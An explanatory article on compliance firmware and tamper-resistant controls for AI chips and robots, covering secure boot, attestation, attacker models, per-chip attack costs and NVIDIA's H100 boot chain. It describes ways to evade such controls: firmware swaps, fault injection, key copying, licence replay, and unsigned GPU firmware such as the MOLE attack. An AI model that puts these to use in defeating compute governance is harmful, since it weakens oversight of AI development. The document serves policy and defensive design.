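# Compliance firmware in AI hardware: how tamper-resistant control chips are built, and why physical access can defeat them

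## What compliance firmware does and what removing it means

Compliance firmware is low-level software that enforces a rule the device's owner did not choose and may not want. The rule might be that an AI chip runs only code its maker has approved, reports which country it is in, or stops working when a licence expires. Much of the recent interest comes from export policy, because a rule built into a chip stays with it wherever it is shipped. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip is abroad, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably find out who has it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local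 data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that with compliance firmware, the users themselves could be the attackers. These users have physical access to the device for as long as they like.

### Firmware, keys and signatures

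*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, defines firmware as the software that gives low-level control of a device's specific hardware. Firmware runs before the operating system starts and keeps running underneath it. A server holds many pieces of firmware, including the motherboard's start-up code, the code of the controller that manages the machine remotely, and the code on each accelerator card. Reinstalling the operating system leaves all of this in place. LoJax, malware that researchers discovered in 2018, hid in start-up firmware and so survived reinstallation. This persistence makes firmware a good place for a compliance rule, but it also makes a malicious replacement hard to notice.

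A cryptographic key is a number too long to guess. Firmware signing uses a pair of keys, a private key that the maker keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a firmware file, the maker computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The maker then combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only the holder of the private key can make a signature that passes this check.

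Two private keys matter in a compliance scheme. The maker keeps its signing key and puts only the matching public key in the device. The public key need not be secret, but it must be impossible to replace. The device also has its own private key for signing statements about itself, which must stay secret even though the attacker owns the chip that holds it.

Some part of the device has to make the first check, and nothing checks that part. It is called the root of trust, which Bartock and colleagues define as a starting point that is implicitly trusted. Often it is a small program in read-only memory. In secure boot, the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and hands over control only if the signature is good. That piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Bartock and colleagues note that an attacker can overwrite a root of trust made only of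 firmware, but nobody, including the maker, can patch one fixed in hardware. They advise keeping the root of trust as small as possible.

Attestation reports which firmware a device has loaded but, unlike secure boot, doesn't stop unapproved firmware from running. The device records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, then signs the list of hashes with its private key and sends it to a remote verifier, who compares them with the hashes of approved versions. Attestation therefore has force only if someone withholds something from a device that fails the check, such as the decryption key for a customer's data.

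A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the person who runs the machine. Cloud customers use these environments to process data that the cloud company should not see. Compliance code that counts computations or prepares reports could also run there, protected from the owner.

Most readers already own a device of this kind. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware prevents the installation of unauthorised applications. Many multiplayer games also rely on a trusted platform module, a small component that stores keys and firmware hashes, to catch cheating by the computers' owners.

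### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident, tamper-responsive

"Tamper-resistant", "tamper-evident" and "tamper-responsive" mean different things, though sellers often blur them. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-resistant measure as one that makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but opening it leaves a trace that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, like the broken foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive device senses the intrusion and reacts, which in a chip usually means erasing the keys.

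O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill and budget to defeat. A measure therefore stops being tamper-proof if an attacker who can defeat it becomes relevant. Tamper-evident seals help only if someone inspects them, so CNAS proposes tamper evidence as a feasible next step where occasional physical inspections are possible.

### The devices concerned

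Data-centre accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for large AI models, have received most of the attention. Their firmware starts the chip, manages its power and clock speed, and runs its links to other chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which draws on a RAND report, Ansari (2026) describes additional security features on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022: keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, secure boot that checks signed firmware, and attestation reports. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. These were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering compute against a determined opponent.

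Robots, drones and vehicles carry smaller computing modules, typically with a processor, memory and perhaps a modest accelerator on one board. A robot's firmware drives the motors and limits their speed and force. A drone's flight-control firmware keeps it level, and in many models also caps its height or broadcasts its identity. A car or truck has dozens of controllers, whose firmware runs the brakes and the engine or battery. In a diesel truck, firmware also keeps the exhaust within legal limits, and some owners have long paid mechanics to delete that function. These machines therefore have compliance firmware, but it enforces rules about movement, airspace and exhaust, not about the AI model that the module runs. Many modules support secure boot, though the company that builds the finished product may have to switch it on.

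Findings about servers may not carry over to a drone. Bartock and colleagues wrote for servers only, but say that other platforms can adapt the practices. Ansari is more cautious, and cites systematic tests that found design flaws and crashes in trusted execution environments based on TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer Arm that is common in embedded devices. Research on physical protection may be hard to apply in the other direction, from small devices to AI accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of it concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat through its enclosure. A designer who borrows from either body of work should check which kind of device it covers.

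### What ships now and what is still a proposal

Leading accelerators ship today with secure boot and attestation. They also ship with optional fleet monitoring, in which server software sends data about each chip to the chipmaker's cloud service. NVIDIA has since made its version compulsory for some foreign customers. Compute metering, operating licences for AI chips and off-switches remain proposals.

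Ansari's April 2026 paper is the most systematic attempt to draw this line. It sorts 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a standard nine-level measure of maturity. "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9, with working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" means levels 4 to 6, which still need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers levels 2 and 3, and "speculative" is level 1. Some mechanisms appear twice because a simple version is more mature than a hardened one. The table lists all 20. Its columns, which are not from Ansari's paper, separate mechanisms that depend on the AI chip itself from those that don't.

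| Rating | Works from outside the chip | Depends on the chip's own firmware or circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud usage records; workload classification with cooperative customers; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; compute licensing by reporting; restrictions on chipmaking equipment | None |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; workload classification that withstands evasion; chip registry; external limits on cluster size; full production controls | Location checks in software; remote attestation for licensing, built on existing commercial features |
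| Requires R&D | None | Compute metering; location checks in hardened hardware; attestation of workloads; proof of training; verifiable claims from a flexHEG processor (an auditable control processor in a secure enclosure); attestation that withstands nation-states; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; on-chip networking limits |

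The empty cell in the top row matters most, because it shows that everything Ansari considers deployable today operates outside the chip. Workload classification is the closest to an exception, since it can use the accelerator's own utilisation figures, but Ansari gives it the top rating only where the customer is not trying to fool it.

Attestation already ships but appears only in the lower rows because Ansari rates the use, not the component. An H100 can already prove to a cloud customer that it runs genuine firmware. Using the same function to hold a hostile owner to a licence is harder, because the features on the H100 do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. The ratings come from a review of published literature rather than tests of devices, with the more cautious view adopted where sources disagreed. They could therefore miss unpublished work, and they give little indication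 of how a mechanism would perform in a laboratory test.

People designing or judging a control cannot assume that a dedicated "compliance chip" is already widely deployed. In December 2024 CNAS found no widely deployed technical means of stopping an unauthorised person from using an exported AI chip. A year later NVIDIA stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company decided to require monitoring of cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. For this it chose its existing monitoring tool, which uses a software agent on the server. This evidence does not rule out a compliance chip elsewhere, since NVIDIA's statement covers only its own products and CNAS notes that defence equipment makes wide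 use of related mechanisms.

Compliance firmware has partial precedents. Intel sells processor features that customers unlock with a licence, which shows that licensing chip features can work commercially when customers are willing. The Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency, had a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data, and CNAS treats it as an example to avoid. CNAS instead proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security for this.

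Legislation may speed up some of this without producing a dedicated chip. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill by early December 2026, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law. The committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits. Under that wording, audits alone could satisfy the law without any change to the chips.

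### Four ways a control fails

An accelerator might be licensed for a set amount of computation, with a control chip that checks the licence and counts the computation used. Someone who wants to evade the limit has four broad options.

If the device will run code that the maker did not sign, the owner can replace the firmware with a version that lacks the rule. Secure boot exists to prevent this, and Ansari expects commercial evaders to look first for devices where it is weak. The firmware can also be replaced before the device arrives. Bartock and colleagues include among the threats to servers that someone could intercept a shipment and substitute malicious firmware or hardware.

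An attacker can bypass the firmware's check without changing the firmware. In fault injection, a physical disturbance at the right moment, such as a voltage change or a laser pulse, can make a processor err and continue as if the licence were valid. The approved code is still in place, so a hash of it taken at start-up would look normal. An attacker can also give the check false information. O'Gara and colleagues describe meters altered to log usage inaccurately and old licences presented again. To prevent reuse, they propose numbering licences so that the chip rejects any older than the last one it accepted, and writing into each licence the identity of the one device it is for. Both remedies depend on memory inside the chip that the owner cannot rewrite.

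Someone with physical access can remove the control chip or cut its connection to power, the network or the accelerator. The effect depends on whether the accelerator can work without the chip. If the chip only sends reports, the reports stop, and somebody has to notice and act. If the accelerator needs regular permission to continue, as in CNAS's proposal, cutting the connection shuts it down. This is a much stronger control, but a network failure or a fault at the licensing authority can also stop an honest customer's machines, and a drone may spend most of its working life out of contact and unable to renew its permission.

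An attacker can also copy the device's private key and use it to sign false reports on an ordinary computer. A verifier who relies on the signature alone cannot tell these reports from real ones, and so cannot know where the accelerator is or what it is doing.

"Extraction" can mean removing the chip or copying its key, so a claim that a control "resists extraction" is of little use until its maker says which. An owner must remove chips by hand, one device at a time, so freeing 10,000 accelerators takes 10,000 operations, each of which may leave marks or a gap on the board. Ansari makes a similar point about laboratory attacks, which are economically implausible across thousands of chips even for a state. But if the maker has put the same key in many devices, a laboratory that copies the key once can use it against all of them, and copying it again takes no effort.

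Designers can give each chip its own key or have many chips share one. Trusted platform modules, for instance, each generate their own unique keys. Theft of a unique key compromises only one identity, which the verifier can remove from its list, whereas rejecting a stolen shared key also rejects every legitimate device that uses it. Theft of a unique key can still do harm, because a computer in a permitted country could use the key to answer for a chip running somewhere else, and no board would be missing a chip.

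## Choosing the attacker the device must withstand

Calling a device "tamper-proof" means little unless the seller also says which attackers it stops. A sealed metal lid stops a curious technician but hardly slows a laboratory that specializes in taking chips apart. Someone therefore has to decide which attackers the device must withstand before anyone can design or test it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the attacker its design must withstand. The proposed design scatters thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each AI chip. The main attacker is a well-funded non-state group with hardware expertise, such as a clandestine $1 billion project, that wants to unlock chips covertly. A harder case adds a state that holds the chips, attacks them openly and may have helped design or make them. The goal is to prevent unauthorised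 use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocks five chips after a year's work has not defeated the design. The same result would be a failure if the control were meant to ground a single dangerous drone, because unlocking one chip would be enough.

CNAS sorts the settings for a control by whether the owner is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It counts a company that dodges a regulation as an adversary, even if the company is not otherwise hostile. It also recommends that the Commerce Department study the likely attackers in each export market and grant licences according to the device's security features. A chip could then be secure enough to export to one country but not to another.

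### Commercial evaders, well-funded groups and states

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, and divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states.

Commercial actors who want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting duty mostly do not tamper with the silicon. They change the firmware where secure boot is weak, look for mistakes in the licence check, or rearrange a job so that monitoring software does not recognise it as AI training. Ansari considers these attacks manageable, in principle, with a hardware root of trust, signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot. The exception is disguising a job, which tamper protection cannot prevent because it involves no tampering.

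Well-resourced non-state groups, working where the authorities leave them alone, can physically attack the hardware, but only selectively. Commercially available tools let them look for keys in a chip's power use or emissions, or disturb its voltage so that a licence check goes wrong. Resisting these attacks requires extra circuitry, and with it more chip area, power and design effort. Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors per circuit leaves room for it. The doubt is only partly justified. Petrie's main design stores nothing but a public key on the chip, so measuring its emissions reveals no secret. The design still needs protection against voltage disturbances, though, and the transistor count does not include the glitch detectors that Petrie's paper suggests adding.

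States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. Ansari's standard is that such attacks should be detectable afterwards, not that a control prevent them. Detection could come from inspection, cross-sections of suspect chips or inconsistencies in a chip registry. This laboratory work does not scale to thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, which would put it in every chip of the production run. A better enclosure around the finished chip would not help against such a backdoor. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a statistical sample of the manufactured chips.

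The tiers are useful, but an attacker in one tier can gain the resources of a higher one. A company in a country under export controls may get help from a state laboratory if its government wants the chips unlocked. A designer who plans only for commercial evaders there assumes that no such help will come. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious and want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, because powerful AI gives some actors a strong incentive to evade the controls.

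A designer who reuses a commercial security component also adopts its assumptions about the attacker. CNAS notes that such components are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that this is partly because chip firms cut back on security testing as they rush to release products before competitors, and buyers are poorly placed to notice.

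### Owners and thieves

A thief in a data centre has to get past guards and cameras, has minutes or hours, and probably gets one attempt. An owner, by contrast, can buy spare units and ruin several while learning how to open one, can stop for a month when an approach fails, and can store a locked chip until somebody else publishes a method. The only alarm the owner faces is the tamper detection the maker built into the device, which has to work while the owner controls the power supply and the room.

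The owner also controls the network connection. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each proposed circuit therefore starts with no allowance when the chip powers on, and stops its part of the chip unless it has recently received a valid licence.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between diverting devices to a secret data centre and tampering with them inside a known one. A smuggler with a secret site can take chips apart and leave them that way. The operator of a known site has less freedom, because to avoid detection they must keep every machine in place and responding to remote checks as usual. This operator also has a business to lose, so penalties matter more.

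### What an attack costs per device

The number of devices matters so much because an attacker can spread the one-off cost of working out an attack across all of them. In a simple model, if that cost is *F*, including salaries, laboratory time and ruined chips, and repeating the attack costs *c* per device, then attacking *n* devices costs *F/n + c* per device.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose *F* is $5 million and *c* is $2,000. Freeing 100 chips then costs $52,000 per chip, while freeing 10,000 costs $2,500 per chip. If a chip is worth $10,000 more to its owner without the control, the owner gains $8,000 per chip after subtracting *c*. The attack breaks even when *n* equals *F* divided by that gain, which is 625 chips. An owner with fewer chips would do better to obey the rule.

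| Chips freed | Cost per chip, separate attack on each (*c* = $2,000) | Cost per chip, one shared key (*c* near zero) | Separate attack, plus a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $52,000 | $50,000 | $57,000 |
| 625 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,500 | $500 | $7,500 |
| 100,000 | $2,050 | $50 | $7,050 |

A high *F* protects only against small owners. Large owners can spread it over so many chips that the cost per chip is very small. O'Gara and colleagues put the number of accelerators used to train a leading model at more than 100,000. An attacker can also spread *F* over devices that other people own. Mechanics who delete exhaust controls from diesel trucks can develop a method once and recover the cost from all their customers. A drone or robot sold in large numbers may therefore attract an attack that no single owner could afford.

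If the per-chip cost *c* exceeds the $10,000 that a freed chip is worth, the attack loses money however many chips the attacker has. Petrie's design aims to raise *c* by making an attacker disable most of the thousands of circuits on every chip without damaging the logic around them. Breakage can raise *c* more than labour does. If one attempt in four destroys a chip that costs $30,000 to replace, breakage adds $10,000 to the cost of each success, which alone would cancel the value of the freed chip in this example.

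A shared secret key removes this protection, because a laboratory that has copied it once can license every other chip, and *c* falls almost to zero. The break-even point falls only from 625 chips to 500, but the total cost for 100,000 chips falls from $205 million to $5 million. If the laboratory publishes the key, other owners pay nothing. They also don't need to open their chips, so the seals stay intact and inspectors find no trace.

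Petrie recommends giving each chip its own secrets, which prevents this. But the authority that issues the licences also has a signing key, and an attacker who steals it can license every chip without touching any of them. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use that key, and giving each batch of chips a separate key to limit the damage from a theft.

The chance of being caught adds to the attacker's costs. If the attacker has a 10% chance of losing $50,000 on each chip, the expected cost rises by $5,000 per chip and the break-even point rises from 625 chips to 1,667. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty equals the value of a freed chip, so the attack never pays. If the penalty instead applies once to the whole operation, a 10% chance of losing $100 million adds $10 million to *F*. That raises the break-even point from 625 chips to 1,875 but makes little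 difference to an attacker with 100,000. Deterring large attackers therefore requires either the penalty or the chance of detection to grow with the number of chips.

The model works best for commercial evaders, who can put a price on what they gain. A state that wants a military system may value a chip freed of its controls at far more than $10,000, so cost alone is unlikely to stop it, though it may still care about being caught.

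### Evidence or prevention

This is the basis of Ansari's case for tamper evidence. Protection should make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, but against a state it only has to ensure that an attack leaves traces someone can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects and remotely monitors sites, and takes environmental samples. These measures don't make diversion impossible, but they expose a state that diverts material to a serious risk of being caught.

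Ansari also lists where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up. The agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce its findings alone, and the nuclear regime took decades to build. The most awkward difference is that a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can be copied like any other file. If an inspector finds a broken seal in June, the training run may have ended in March, and confiscating the chips would not recover the weights.

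Others therefore want the hardware to prevent violations. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a short paper on flexHEG, the enclosed control processor, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure everyone that no credible effort to flout them could succeed. Otherwise, worry about who will release more powerful systems first continues to dominate. On this reasoning, evidence can come too late even when nobody has cheated, because the suspicion that a rival might cheat is enough to keep the race going.

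In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) offer a better way to choose, based on what the owner has promised. If the device only has to support claims about what its owner has done, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, provided nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If the owner has promised something about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the control. Otherwise the owner could keep the promise while it was convenient and then openly bypass the control.

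Tamper evidence may be enough to deter a cloud company from under-reporting its computing, because the company can be fined if an inspector finds the opened case. It won't deter a smuggler whose chips are in a building that no inspector will ever enter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof chip as a tamper-evident one with enforcement built in, and rates it as moderately feasible within one to five years. The enforcement destroys the chip's capabilities, so a false alarm can ruin an honest owner's expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore include a low rate of false alarms in their design requirements. CNAS would start with tamper evidence and add further hardening later, to reduce the need for physical inspections.

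Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips and policy, warns against relying on hardware mechanisms too early in his essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024). The state of the designs supports his caution. As of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated either flexHEG or Petrie's off-switch circuits, or tested them against physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects any mechanism that uses the same chip to run the AI work and check it to have design flaws that nobody can repair, unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of insecure chips.

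A government risks replacing a working control with an untested one. O'Gara and colleagues say reliable hardware controls could justify relaxing export restrictions, but add that confidence in them might first have to be extremely high. Ansari advises legislators to fund the missing research rather than pass laws that assume its results.

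## Making the device run only approved firmware

An owner can remove a rule written in firmware by loading different firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a control called offline licensing that depends entirely on preventing this. An AI chip counts its clock cycles and halts once it has used up its licence, a small file that a regulator has signed. CNAS had proposed the general idea, as had Kulp and colleagues in a 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. Petrie worked out a minimal version that needs no new hardware, so a chipmaker could send it as an update to chips already in use. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

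Secure boot prevents a device from running unapproved firmware. The U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI UEFI Secure Boot* presents it as a defence against bootkits, malware that runs so early in start-up that antivirus software does not detect it. On most PCs the owner can switch secure boot off or add new keys, but a compliance device has to remove both options.

### The steps of a secure boot

When the device powers on, the processor runs its root of trust from the boot ROM, read-only memory whose contents the chipmaker fixed when it made the chip. The owner therefore can't rewrite this code to skip the first check.

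The boot ROM needs the maker's public key or a fingerprint of it. Chipmakers usually store this in fuses, microscopic links that cannot be restored once burned. If the chip stores only the fingerprint, which takes less space, the key can come with the firmware, and the chip checks it against the fingerprint before using it. Without this check, an owner could sign their own firmware with their own key and supply both. Many modules sold to robot and drone makers come with blank fuses and will run any firmware until the company that builds the product burns them.

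When the device starts, the boot ROM checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the signature on the next. This stops modified firmware from running, provided that the chip copies each file into memory the owner cannot access and checks the copy. If the chip checks the file in its original storage and reads it again later to run it, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

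Signatures don't expire on their own, so firmware released before the control existed still passes the check. To block it, the chip can keep a version counter that only goes up and reject any firmware numbered below the count. The counter can be built from fuses, with the chip burning another fuse at each step. Someone has to advance the counter, and Petrie proposes that the factory do this on new chips and that owners be asked to do it on old ones, with an attestation report as proof.

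Fuse counters also run out of bits. Petrie would use the same kind of counter to stop owners from reusing licences, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. The example licence in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If each licence burns one bit, 100 bits last less than two years of continuous use. Larger licences would make the bits last longer, but if a regulator stopped issuing licences, the chips would take longer to halt. Honest owners would also lose more when a chip loses power, because in this design that erases the unused part of its licence.

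Chips also have debug ports, which engineers use to halt a processor, read its memory and change the code it runs. An open port makes the signature checks almost useless, because an attacker can let approved firmware load and then alter it. The factory can burn a fuse to close the port permanently, but makers often prefer a lock they can reopen, so that they can examine faulty chips that customers return. Anyone who holds the key to that lock can bypass the firmware checks on every chip that accepts that key, so the key needs as much protection as the signing key.

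The last step is the signed update, which lets the maker repair flaws without giving anyone else a way to install code. The device accepts a new file only if its signature is valid and its version number is high enough. But owners can choose not to update, so if one release has a flaw that disables the control, an owner who has that release can keep using it indefinitely. Petrie proposes giving owners a reason to update by making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases.

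### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

According to NVIDIA, its Volta generation of GPUs authenticated their start-up firmware. The later Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper, which includes the H100, added an on-chip root of trust and start-up measurements that a remote party can check.

NVIDIA publishes little about how the parts fit together. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and messages intercepted on a server with eight H100s. The paper describes a chain that can begin outside the GPU, with a small security controller made by Microchip. It continues through three processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, and the Secure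 Processor.

NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, states that the external controller authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it. The controller also provides rollback protection and can revoke keys. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* states that the Foundation Security Processor has its own unchangeable boot ROM. Both the controller and this boot ROM check the processor's firmware, so the check inside the chip remains even if an owner swaps the external controller.

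The firmware for the GPU System Processor comes with the driver, which is ordinary software on a server that the owner controls. The driver puts the files in unprotected memory and sends the Foundation Security Processor their location, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. That processor copies the first file and verifies it before letting it run. The first file then loads and verifies the main firmware. The owner therefore has access to every file before it reaches the chip, but can't change one undetected. A new driver can also include new GPU firmware, which would suit a compliance update.

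NVIDIA also burns a unique private key into each GPU at manufacture. For the newer Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A verifier compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. A GPU that fails these checks does not shut itself down; that would require extra firmware of the kind Petrie proposes.

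According to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but according to the company's patents, the Secure Processor does. Gu and colleagues argue that both are inside the trusted boundary, so it makes no difference to security. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but anyone who wanted to add a licence check would have to know which processor does what, and at present only NVIDIA knows.

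Genuine firmware can still receive bad instructions. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU System Processor encrypt their messages' content but leave most of the metadata readable and open to change. Someone who controls the server might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too. A compliance rule that relied on messages from the server would have to withstand the same interference, which secure boot would not prevent.

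Confidential computing is NVIDIA's name for the mode that protects a customer's work from the machine's operator. On the researchers' server, it supported only one GPU at a time, so they could not test more together. NVIDIA has since changed this, as the table shows. NVLink is the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs.

| Generation and mode | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic between GPUs |
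|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original mode | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain |

NVIDIA left out encryption in the second Hopper mode to improve performance. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for it, but the software came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user with eight B200s reported that the links disappeared in confidential mode, and a later post confirmed that such systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list the B200 for multi-GPU use. NVIDIA says the current generation, Rubin, protects a whole rack as one unit, and it lists that rack as in full production.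 These claims are NVIDIA's own, and there is no independent study of Rubin comparable to the one on the H100.

Speed is no longer much of an objection. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its own measurements on the B300 show output per GPU falling by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Scale is a harder problem. Going from one GPU to 72 is a large step, but a leading training run uses more than 100,000 accelerators, so applying a rule to the whole run would require combining reports from well over a thousand racks.

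### A chain with a missing link

Arm designs the Mali GPUs that many companies build into chips for phones and small computers. A microcontroller inside each GPU schedules the GPU's work and manages its memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) examines systems where the operating system's driver loads this microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file and nothing checks the firmware's signature.

Lu and colleagues exploited the gap in an attack called MOLE, also from 2025. The attack requires control of the operating system's kernel, which an outside hacker would have to gain first but the device's owner often already has. The attacker replaces the firmware file, and the new firmware can then copy data out of memory that a trusted execution environment is supposed to protect, at more than 40 megabytes a second, or alter an AI model's results while everything looks normal. Even a perfect secure boot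 on the main processor doesn't prevent this, because its chain of checks doesn't extend to the microcontroller.

Hasan's proposed repair puts the check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The driver still fetches the firmware, but must pass it to the monitor with a signature and a version number. The monitor hashes the firmware, verifies the signature, compares the version with a stored counter, writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against changes.

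The design is sensible, but the test provides little evidence about how it would work on a real device. Hasan emulated the whole system on Google Colab, a cloud service, with a text file standing in for the protected version counter. Without the check, all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version succeeded; with it, none did. These results confirm that the program follows its own rules, but not that a Mali chip would lock the memory or that an attacker couldn't change the file between the hash and the write. The average delay of 1.56 milliseconds was also measured in the emulation, not on a phone.

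The published rule for checking firmware versions also contains a mistake. It accepts firmware only if the version is higher than the last one accepted, and then records the new version. A device that loads its firmware at every start would reject the same valid file the second time. The rule should accept any version equal to or higher than the stored one. In a boot ROM, this mistake could have disabled every device in the first production run.

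Hasan also assumes that the attacker has no physical access and cannot compromise the secure monitor. The first assumption does not hold for compliance firmware, because the attacker may be the device's owner. FAARM would still block the easy attack, in which an owner replaces a firmware file and restarts the device. Anyone assessing a drone or robot module should ask for a list of every processor on it that loads firmware and what checks the firmware on each.

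### Open and closed designs

Instead of a private design, a maker can use one that anybody can read. Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, a design for a complete security chip, in 2019. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller block that chip designers can build into a larger processor, such as an accelerator. Both projects publish their circuit designs, boot ROM code and firmware.

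The case for openness is strongest when the two sides distrust each other. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check a compliance processor for hidden surveillance or control, which the owner would fear, and for deliberate weaknesses, which would let insiders escape the rule. A government is unlikely to trust a foreign company's assurances about either. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the compliance functions in a separate block of the chip, so the maker can publish that block and keep the accelerator around it secret.

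The H100's closed design limits what outsiders can check. Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status, to see how many the server could still read in confidential mode. The GPU hid almost all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so the researchers could only ask the company why these remained exposed.

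Makers have reasons to keep a design secret, since publishing it helps competitors and saves attackers some of the work of finding a weak spot. But secrecy protects a chip only until someone takes it apart, and it also keeps away researchers who would have reported the flaws they found.

Outside evaluation under a confidentiality agreement is a compromise. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100 passed the US government's standard for cryptographic modules at Level 2. Corsec is a consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, but the certificate is official. Level 2 is the second of four levels, and its physical requirements centre on evidence of tampering. The validation provides useful assurance about the cryptography, but it does not show that the chip can withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

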